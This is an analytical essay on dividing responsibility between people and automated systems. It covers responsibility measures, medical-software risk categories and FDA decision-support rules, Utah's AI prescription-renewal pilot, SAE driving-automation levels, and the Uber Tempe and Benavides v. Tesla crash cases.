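The entropy share is an average over many claims, but the patient wants to know about one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for a single event. The first compares the conclusion a rational person would reach from all the available information with the conclusions they would reach from the machine's information alone and from their own alone. The closer the combined conclusion is to the one from the machine's information alone, the smaller the person's share. The second is how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew.

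In their example, an alert system classifies something as a real signal. Based on the alert alone, the probability that the signal is real would be 72%. But the person has seen strong evidence against it, which alone would put the probability at 1%. Combining the two gives 8%. The person rejects the alert, but the alert turns out to have been right. The person's share of the information is 79%, and the action gets the top score for reasonableness because rejecting the alert was the best choice given the evidence.

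This protects people who make good decisions and are unlucky, but it works badly for a clerk who never opens the file. The clerk's only information is the recommendation, so the clerk's share is 0. If recommendations are usually right, signing is also reasonable given what the clerk knows. An investigator would have to ask separately whether it was reasonable not to open the file.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, first ask whether a person working without the AI would have made the same mistake. If not, they hold the AI responsible, along with whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases to a person. This makes sense for the systems they mainly consider, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. It fits the insurer less well, because the insurer's clerk sees every claim and might have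 decided one correctly alone but gone wrong after reading "not covered". The mechanism for passing on cases worked, so it would make more sense to consider the insurer's responsibility for setting the clerk's pace.

### What an organisation would have to record

The insurer needs only four counts to estimate the entropy share roughly: the recommendations to pay that the clerk accepted, those the clerk reversed, and the same two counts for recommendations to refuse. In the example above, a typical day's counts would be 147 accepted and 3 reversed for each kind. One day isn't enough, because a few more or fewer reversals would change the share considerably.

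The log should also include everything else the software showed the clerk. Suppose the clerk reverses a recommendation whenever the software displays a low confidence score. If the log leaves out the scores, these reversals will look like the clerk's own contribution, even though the clerk is following the software. The calculation also assumes that neither the clerk nor the software changes over the period, so the insurer should do it separately for new and experienced clerks, and for mornings and late afternoons if clerks tire.

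To measure the degree of responsibility, the insurer would need both a log of approvals and a record of its own rules, including whose signature each outcome required, who could overrule that outcome, and what happened to a claim if the clerk did nothing. To calculate blame, it would also need to know what it had told clerks about the software's error rate, and what they should have learned from training or earlier mistakes. Quotas and disciplinary records would help it estimate what clerks risked by refusing.

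If several reviewers vote on each case, even complete logs may not be enough to measure each person's share of the decision. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) argues that majority voting makes it impossible to identify one reviewer's causal value, although we can still measure a group's. In its test, removing an entire "rubber-stamp" group and retraining the model changed the confirmation rate by only 0.31 percentage points.

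In academic peer review, records of who contributed what can show where a judgment came from, but not whether the reviewer has taken responsibility for it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) discusses this further limit and recommends identifying the judgments that a person must be able to understand and defend. The insurer could apply this by picking a few refusals at random each day and asking the clerk who signed them to explain, with the file open, why the policy doesn't cover the treatment.

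## Medical software: categories based on how the output is used

An insurer can measure its clerks' approvals after they have worked for a few weeks, but a regulator usually has to assess software before anyone relies on it. A common reference for medical software is *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), known as N12, from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. N12 sorts software into four categories by the impact its output could have on a patient or on public health.

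N12 applies to software that has a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and isn't part of a hardware device. This probably leaves out our insurer's system, whose purpose is to work out what a policy covers, although a wrong refusal can keep a patient from treatment just as a wrong diagnosis can.

### Two axes and nine cells

The category depends on a statement in which the manufacturer describes what the software is for. One part of the statement gives the significance of the output for the healthcare decision:

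- **Treat or diagnose.** Someone will use the output to take immediate or near-term action, such as giving a therapy or detecting a disease.
- **Drive clinical management.** The output helps with treatment or diagnosis, or picks up early signs of disease, and so guides the next test or treatment.
- **Inform clinical management.** The output sets out options or gathers information, and doesn't trigger any immediate or near-term action.

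The other part is the state of the patient's condition. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. A condition is serious if treatment isn't normally urgent, but either accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

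| Patient's condition | Output informs | Output drives | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest impact. One of IMDRF's own examples is software that analyses heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. We can place it in three steps:

1. The manufacturer presents the output as an aid to diagnosis. Such aids count as driving clinical management, so the software belongs in the middle column.
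2. The arrhythmias in question progress moderately and don't normally need urgent treatment, so the condition is serious.
3. The serious row and the "drives" column meet at Category II.

The same program would be in Category III if the manufacturer claimed that it diagnosed arrhythmia itself. It would also be in Category III if the manufacturer still called it an aid but extended the statement to arrhythmias that can kill within minutes, because software for several conditions takes the highest category that applies to any of them. A program that only stored the readings for a doctor to review later would be in Category I.

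### What the categories leave out

N12 classifies the risk of an output in its intended use, regardless of how autonomously the software acts. Software that analyses brain scans so that doctors can choose a treatment for an acute stroke is in Category IV. A phone app that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper is in Category III, although it acts without human review. The stroke software ranks higher because the patient is in more danger.

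*Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, a summary by the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the categories as based on how the output is used for healthcare decisions. More exactly, they are based on how the manufacturer says people will use it. Liability isn't one of the criteria, and a category doesn't create legal obligations by itself, since each country has its own rules for medical devices.

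IMDRF lists many other factors that affect safety, including how much users depend on the output and whether they can detect errors in it. It also warns that users may stop questioning inaccurate output once they are "habituated and over-reliant". These factors don't change the software's category. But the definitions of serious and non-serious conditions assume that users can detect wrong recommendations. For serious conditions, the reason is that treatment isn't normally urgent. This assumption is doubtful, because a doctor may have only a few minutes for each appointment even when the disease progresses slowly.

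### What the 2025 document adds

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, lists the degree of autonomy among the features that a manufacturer may need to describe. The document covers all medical device software, including software built into hardware.

| Degree of autonomy | How the output affects care |
|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A user considers it when making a decision |
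| Supervised | It takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can intervene |
| Conditionally autonomous | It takes effect without a user in some cases, and goes to a user in others |
| Autonomous | It takes effect without any user intervention |

N81 supplements N12 rather than replacing it, and it doesn't classify devices, so describing software as autonomous doesn't by itself move it to another cell. EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry's federation, commented that some people had taken the draft for a replacement. It proposed a sentence to say otherwise, which the final version includes.

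Taken literally, the lowest degree of autonomy requires the user to consider the output, so a system whose approver signs everything unread would not be "non-autonomous". However, the manufacturer chooses the description, and it can't know how carefully each hospital's staff will read the output.

IMDRF suggests asking whether the user has adequate time to review the basis for the output, whether frequent alerts could make people stop noticing them, and whether the software is a single point of failure. These questions would expose an approval that is only nominal. They are optional, and a manufacturer would answer them for the intended use. A hospital that later halved the time allowed for each case would need to ask them again.

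The longest worked example in N81 shows that a system can have a human in the loop for some patients and not for others. The software searches health records for signs of prediabetes and shows a clinician the patients whose risk exceeds a threshold. The clinician decides what to do about them. But nobody tells the clinician about patients below the threshold, so if the software misses someone, no clinician has approved the decision not to follow up. The software, or whoever chose the threshold, made that decision.

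IMDRF recognises this danger but still considers the impact fairly low, because prediabetes isn't urgent and ordinary care offers other chances to find it. That is a sensible judgment about risk, but a low risk doesn't mean that a clinician decided. The example also shows how loosely people can describe a purpose. Its heading calls the software a "primary diagnostic", which suggests that it diagnoses in N12's sense. The discussion, however, treats it as an aid, which suggests that it only drives clinical management.

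N81 also recommends assigning a risk category before considering risk controls. If a doctor's review is a risk control, it shouldn't lower the category. Yet under N12, a manufacturer can get a lower category by presenting the output as an aid to the doctor's diagnosis instead of as a diagnosis. The doctor's review then counts as part of the intended use, so it lowers the category before any doctor has reviewed an output.

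### The American test of independent review

In the United States, the possibility of a doctor's review can determine whether software is legally a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

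1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

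The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which it expects to increase when people must act quickly.

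This is closer than N12 to a test of whether an approval is a decision, since it covers information and, to some extent, time. But the legal test is what the manufacturer intends the software to make possible, so a program can pass by giving doctors everything they need for a review that they never carry out. Looking at the basis may not protect doctors either. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, doctors who thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer.

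### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 version, then issued another replacement on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) describe the changes to the third criterion as perhaps the most substantive. The 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

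For example, a manufacturer can now offer a program that recommends one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It can also offer a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the heart program if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

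Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA doesn't define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate" or when a decision is "time critical". The FDA moved the rule about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect. The guidance also doesn't explain how the criteria apply to newer products such as medical chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals.

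The new policy lets unregulated software suggest a single option (level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation), whereas the old policy only let it narrow the options (level 3). A list at least makes the doctor choose, although a busy doctor may always take the first item. The old policy also had a drawback, because it seemed to require a list even when only one treatment was suitable, and adding unsuitable treatments wouldn't have given the doctor any more of a real choice.

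The FDA now also accepts a more general summary of how the software works, and wants manufacturers to put the most relevant information first. This may help doctors review the software's output better, since they are more likely to read a short summary than a manual.

### When the doctor has no time to review

Suppose a clinic that books a patient every ten minutes uses the antibiotic program for infections that are serious in N12's sense. The program is in Category I if the manufacturer says it informs doctors of an option, and in Category II if the manufacturer says its output guides the next treatment. A doctor who prescribes whatever appears on the screen is in effect using it to treat, which would be Category III, even though the program and the patient are the same.

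The American rule on urgency concerns how soon the patient needs a decision, so it doesn't solve this. An infection that can wait until tomorrow isn't an emergency, but the doctor still has only ten minutes to examine the patient, choose a drug and write the notes. The clinic set that limit, much as our insurer set the clerk's quota, and neither the category nor the FDA's criteria would reflect it.

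Doctors also approve things quickly without AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes how primary care practices often handle repeat prescriptions. A doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests, with limited review of each patient's recent test results or changes in health. The office concedes that precise national data on how thorough these reviews are is scarce. If a practice added AI recommendations to such a queue, the doctor probably wouldn't start reading more.

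If a patient is harmed, the doctor will still be the first to face scrutiny under malpractice law. American courts generally compare the doctor's care with what a reasonably competent doctor would have given. "The software recommended it" is a weak defence, particularly if the manufacturer told doctors on the label to use their own judgment. The manufacturer avoids device regulation because a doctor can review the output. This independent-review criterion could even make the doctor's position worse, because the information that would have revealed the mistake may have been on the screen, and the doctor could be faulted for not checking it.

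Courts judge competence partly by what other doctors do, so the doctor could reply that colleagues approve recommendations just as quickly. This might help, but a common practice can still be careless, and the argument would be awkward to make in front of a jury.

### A retinal test without a doctor's interpretation

Some systems are explicitly designed to make the decision themselves. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and no doctor has to interpret them. The result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year.

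The system would probably be in Category III because it diagnoses a serious condition. A program that only helped an eye specialist diagnose the same disease would be in Category II. More importantly, the system doesn't require anyone at the clinic to check its diagnosis, which most of the staff couldn't do. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, has argued that makers of autonomous diagnostic AI should accept liability for its errors when clinics use it as directed, and the company has said it does.

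Such a commitment doesn't stop a patient from suing the clinic, which could still be at fault for taking poor photographs or failing to make the referral. But it puts the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis on the company that can improve the software. Under N12, the system would be in the same category whether or not its maker had made the commitment.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is moving a decision from doctors to software in stages. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), 192 drugs are eligible. The system can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment or renew controlled substances. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state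 and federal laws don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* and Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describe the pilot's three phases. The table's last column gives the closest match in N81.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Degree of autonomy |
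|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Non-autonomous |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system issues it | Supervised |
| 3 | Later patients | A random sample of renewals | Conditionally autonomous |

Phase 2 is only a loose match, because a doctor may review a renewal after the patient has taken the pills. Phase 3 is only conditionally autonomous, because the system is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

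The N12 category would probably change as well, even if the software and the drugs stayed the same. In Phase 1, the output helps a doctor decide about a serious condition, which is Category II. In Phase 3, it treats the patient, which is Category III, or possibly Category IV, because IMDRF counts a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without support from specialised professionals.

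Doctors formally decide every case in Phase 1, and the results suggest that they contribute more than Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, implies. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, he says that doctors are in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they were evidently not approving all of them. However, the sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data. The state has begun an independent review.

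At these rates, the system would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. In Phase 3, most of those 65 would go to a pharmacy without a doctor seeing them, unless the system had improved or had learned to refer them to a doctor. This might do little harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the pilot, Doctronic's analyses rated the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

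The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a licensed practitioner to reassess the patient for problems such as side effects and new drug interactions, and it called for the state to suspend the pilot. According to News From The States, officials declined because doctors still had to review each refill in Phase 1. This answers the objection only during Phase 1. However, the board was describing what doctors ought to do, and if many of them approve refills from a queue with little review, the pilot might not be much worse than ordinary care.

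A reviewing doctor's ability to catch a problem also depends on which records the doctor can see. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient has collected, whereas a full medical record may also show that the patient's kidneys are failing or that another doctor recently stopped the drug. A doctor who had only the dispensing record and the patient's answers could miss such problems even after reading everything carefully. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or have a free remote appointment, though patients could decline both. It added safeguards for some riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, for example, the system would have to ask about bleeding and send the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying.

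The same memorandum addresses Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be held liable for malpractice, denied that there was a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and removing the other two provisions for the pilot's renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic, through its AI and with doctors reviewing the output in Phase 1, was "as a functional matter" exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

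This assigns responsibility by who actually decides, even while a doctor signs every renewal. It leaves open how the company and that doctor would share the blame for a mistake in Phase 1. The American College of Physicians wants clear lines of responsibility before anyone considers reducing physician review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

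## Cars: levels based on who performs the driving task

The usual levels for automated cars are based on which parts of driving the person and the system each perform, because nobody can approve every movement of a steering wheel the way a doctor can approve a prescription before the pharmacy fills it. The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, which the engineering standards body first published in 2014. SAE International (2021) says the main changes in the latest edition clarify the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and add terms for remote support. That edition was still current in July 2026, though ISO's equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

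### Dividing up the driving

SAE calls the work of operating a car in traffic the dynamic driving task. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not deciding where to go or when to leave. SAE calls watching and responding together object and event detection and response.

Every system below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways in good weather. If the system fails or leaves those conditions, there has to be a fallback, in which either someone takes over the driving or the car comes to a stable stop, preferably out of traffic.

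| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

If a mattress falls off a lorry on the motorway, the driver of a car at Level 2 or below has to notice it and respond, even if the car might brake by itself. From Level 3, the system has to do this. If the car then approaches thick fog that the system can't handle, a Level 3 system prompts the person to take over. A Level 4 system may do the same, but it has to be able to stop safely if the person is asleep. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever an ordinary human driver reasonably could.

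A higher level doesn't necessarily mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, and SAE considers a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather much harder to build. The levels also apply to features rather than whole cars, so the same car might be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 when it parks itself.

### Expected roles

SAE describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", although it largely adopted them from a German government institute's report called *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*. SAE also strongly discourages saying that a driver or a system "has control", because "control" means different things in law and engineering. J3016 therefore doesn't support the argument that a driver had control because the car was at Level 2, or that the driver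 is responsible because they had control.

The levels are based on what each party is supposed to do. In SAE's examples, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and a person who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the one who is supposed to be ready to take over. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the system to do, and SAE says no set of tests could conclusively verify the level.

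This makes sense for classifying products, because otherwise a car's level would change whenever its driver looked at a phone. But it means we can't tell from the level who was watching the road before a particular crash. Our insurer's clerk would likewise count as the reviewer of every claim, even those the clerk never read.

### Watching the road and waiting for a request

Responsibility is hardest to assign at Levels 2 and 3, where the person and the system depend on each other. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises throughout. The driver is on the loop rather than in it, because the car acts without waiting for approval. The car may also stop assisting without notice. In one of SAE's examples, a camera fails and a Level 1 steering feature switches itself off, so the driver has to start steering immediately.

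At Level 3, the person may look away but has to be "receptive" to a request to take over. SAE compares this to noticing a ringing telephone, which people can do without listening for it. The person is also supposed to respond to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even if the system makes no request.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control. Twenty-six people travelled at 70 mph in a simulator, with and without something to read, and were asked to take over when there was no emergency. The distances below show how far a car travels at 70 mph in the times measured.

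| Time to take over | Not reading | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s (62 m) | 3.17 s (99 m) |
| Median | 4.56 s (143 m) | 6.06 s (190 m) |
| Slowest | 25.75 s (806 m) | 20.99 s (657 m) |

The slowest times are probably not typical of emergencies, when people respond faster. But drivers don't necessarily drive well as soon as they take the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

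SAE expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after requesting that the driver take over. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping generally allow ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. Ten seconds would have been enough for most participants in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, but not for the slowest.

A Level 2 driver gets no such allowance, because in theory they are already watching. But the automation leaves them little else to do, and people are poor at watching, as the research on automation bias would suggest. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT reported on 20 volunteers who each drove a car with driver assistance for a month. Those whose cars could both steer and control speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The sample was small, but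 such a change would be dangerous, because the driver may trust the system most when a situation arises that it can't handle.

### British and German law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use SAE's levels, but it makes a similar distinction based on whether a person is supervising the car. A car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A system that needs a driver to watch the road therefore can't qualify as self-driving, even if its manufacturer calls it that.

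If a car does qualify, the Act makes the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge", who generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for whether the car continues to drive safely and legally. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as having insurance, and can lose the immunity by not taking over in the time allowed after a request to do so.

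If that period were six seconds, about half of the people who were reading in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have lost their immunity before taking over. By setting its length, the regulator would in effect be deciding how many ordinary people to blame. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

Under 2017 amendments to German law, someone who activates a Level 3 system is still legally the driver, even while the car is steering. They may turn their attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over when the system asks, or when it is obvious that they should. SAE would call this person a "fallback-ready user", and a driver only once they took over. In Britain, someone with the same tasks can be an immune user-in-charge.

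Germany's 2021 rules for cars that need no driver require a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the system off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but who doesn't have to watch continuously. The vehicle's registered keeper remains liable for most injuries regardless of fault, so a victim can usually get compensation without proving who made the mistake.

Manufacturers can also voluntarily accept responsibility. Mercedes-Benz, which began selling a Level 3 system called Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, said it would take responsibility for crashes that the system caused while driving. Like the commitment by the maker of the retinal test, this gives the company a reason to prevent errors. But responsibility can still be disputed when the system asks the person to take over and the person is slow to respond.

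### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing an automated Volvo in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing, when the car hit and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. It kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. After it identified the emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her, and that an attentive operator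 would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or at least to slow down.

The investigators also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving, and had recently reduced the crew from two operators to one. Its managers could have checked videos of the operators at work but rarely did.

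The car's SAE level would have been misleading here, because SAE classifies a test car by the level its makers intend for the finished product, even if the test needs a supervising driver. Uber was developing a driverless taxi, which would be Level 4, where the people inside are passengers. But Vasquez had the duties of a Level 2 driver.

In 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

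There was a good case for blaming Vasquez, because watching the road was her main job and she could have done it. But Uber knew that operators might stop paying attention, and it removed both the second person and the automatic brake that might have compensated. Prosecuting only the operator made her look like a moral crumple zone. She could have been held responsible for looking away, and Uber's managers, at least morally, for relying so heavily on her to keep watching.

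### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury in Miami did divide the blame in a later case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Carrier Management (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote that the car then hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides died and Angulo was seriously injured.

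McGee wasn't a defendant at the trial because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025). They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and hadn't warned drivers adequately. Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before trial.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was more than $42 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

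The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three features that the plaintiffs said Autopilot lacked: a block on using it on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

The first two relate directly to SAE's division of roles. Level 3 and 4 systems have to refuse to operate outside their design conditions, but at Level 2 the driver decides when it is appropriate to use the system. A system that works on roads it wasn't designed for can therefore still qualify as Level 2. SAE also says that monitoring the user is mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, as a precaution against misuse such as "over-reliance due to complacency", but doesn't require it. So a car can meet the definition of Level 2 and still have a defective design.

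The third feature shows how both the person and the system can fail to respond to a danger. Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports that the plaintiffs showed jurors video in which the car's system had identified the edge of the road, the stop marking, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian. At Level 2, the system had no duty to act on all of this information. Responding was ultimately McGee's job, but he was looking for his phone and didn't have the information.

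### Tesla's case against the verdict

Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash, because he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and because he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. If the pedal did override the cruise control, McGee was controlling the speed himself, so the division of work would have been closer to Level 1 than Level 2. That makes it harder to blame the crash on the automation.

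Tesla also said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts had only speculated that their proposed features would have changed McGee's behaviour. This is a serious objection to the claim that the design caused the crash. A camera might have warned McGee when he bent down, but nobody can be sure he would have looked up in time. If Autopilot had refused to operate on that road, he might or might not have reached for the phone.

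The Chamber points out that extra features can make a car more dangerous. A car that brakes for objects beside the lane may also brake for dangers that don't exist and be hit from behind. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by the technology available when the manufacturer made the product, so a 2019 car doesn't have to match later ones.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, or roughly $127 million. Reducing the damages wouldn't by itself change the finding that Tesla was 33% responsible.

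### Whether drivers knowingly accept the duty

Tesla says its features are for "fully attentive" drivers, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025) notes. Drivers who turn them on have been told to supervise them and can turn them off at any time, so perhaps they have accepted responsibility for whatever happens when they don't pay attention. The Chamber similarly argues that drivers in 2019 knew they had to monitor systems like Autopilot.

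This is a good reason to blame McGee. Nobody needs a manual to know that it is dangerous to look for a phone on the floor of a car going 62 mph. He also had far more freedom than the insurer's clerk, since he could have left the phone where it was or stopped the car. Even if his attention had been drifting for a while, he made a distinct choice to reach down.

But it isn't clear how well he understood the arrangement. According to EVMagz, Judge Bloom referred to McGee's testimony that "he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision". Tesla itself says he neither read nor followed its warnings. If so, he may have known in general that he should watch the road without understanding what Autopilot would fail to do. A driver who was clearly told about a particular limitation and acknowledged it has accepted more responsibility.

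Agreeing to a duty also doesn't make someone able to perform it. A driver can sincerely promise to watch the road for three hours and then stop paying attention after one. If a manufacturer knows that many drivers will do this, the drivers' promises don't excuse the manufacturer from taking reasonable precautions. Florida's test for a defective design depends on how safely a product performs when people use it as intended "or in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and inattention can be foreseeable even when the instructions forbid it.

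Finally, Benavides and Angulo hadn't agreed to anything. In the first trial over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, a California jury sided with Tesla, according to Fortune (2023). That crash killed the car's driver, and Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that he had been drinking. It describes *Benavides* as the first such case in which the victim was a third party. A driver who accepts the risk may weaken their own claim against the manufacturer, but can hardly waive the rights of someone standing beside the road.

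The jury's percentages are rough, with no obvious way to show that Tesla deserved 33% of the blame rather than 20% or 40%. Still, dividing the blame fits the facts better than assigning it by who was officially driving. McGee was responsible for taking his eyes off the road, and if the jury was right about the design, Tesla was responsible for making that too easy.

### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

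At Level 4 there is no driver inside the car to blame. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes this kind of change, distinguishing direct control, such as being able to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust its performance. The paper notes that the US Department of Transportation's AV 3.0 document no longer assumed that an automated vehicle needed human control. Responsibility for a driverless taxi would then fall mainly on the people who design, test and dispatch it.

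Someone may still help the car from a distance, and SAE distinguishes two ways of doing this. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, which isn't automation. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, while the system continues to perform the whole driving task.

In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote human assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. Under SAE's definitions, the system did all the driving, but the assistant made the only difficult decision, which was whether the car could safely continue.

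Suppose the bag had something heavy in it and the car hit it. The system performed the manoeuvre, as the levels would lead us to expect, but it wouldn't have gone forward without the assistant. We would want to know how clear the picture was, how long the assistant had to look at it and how many other cars were waiting, though none of this would change the car's level. A company that gave each assistant too many cars would be acting much like the insurer that gave its clerk 300 claims.

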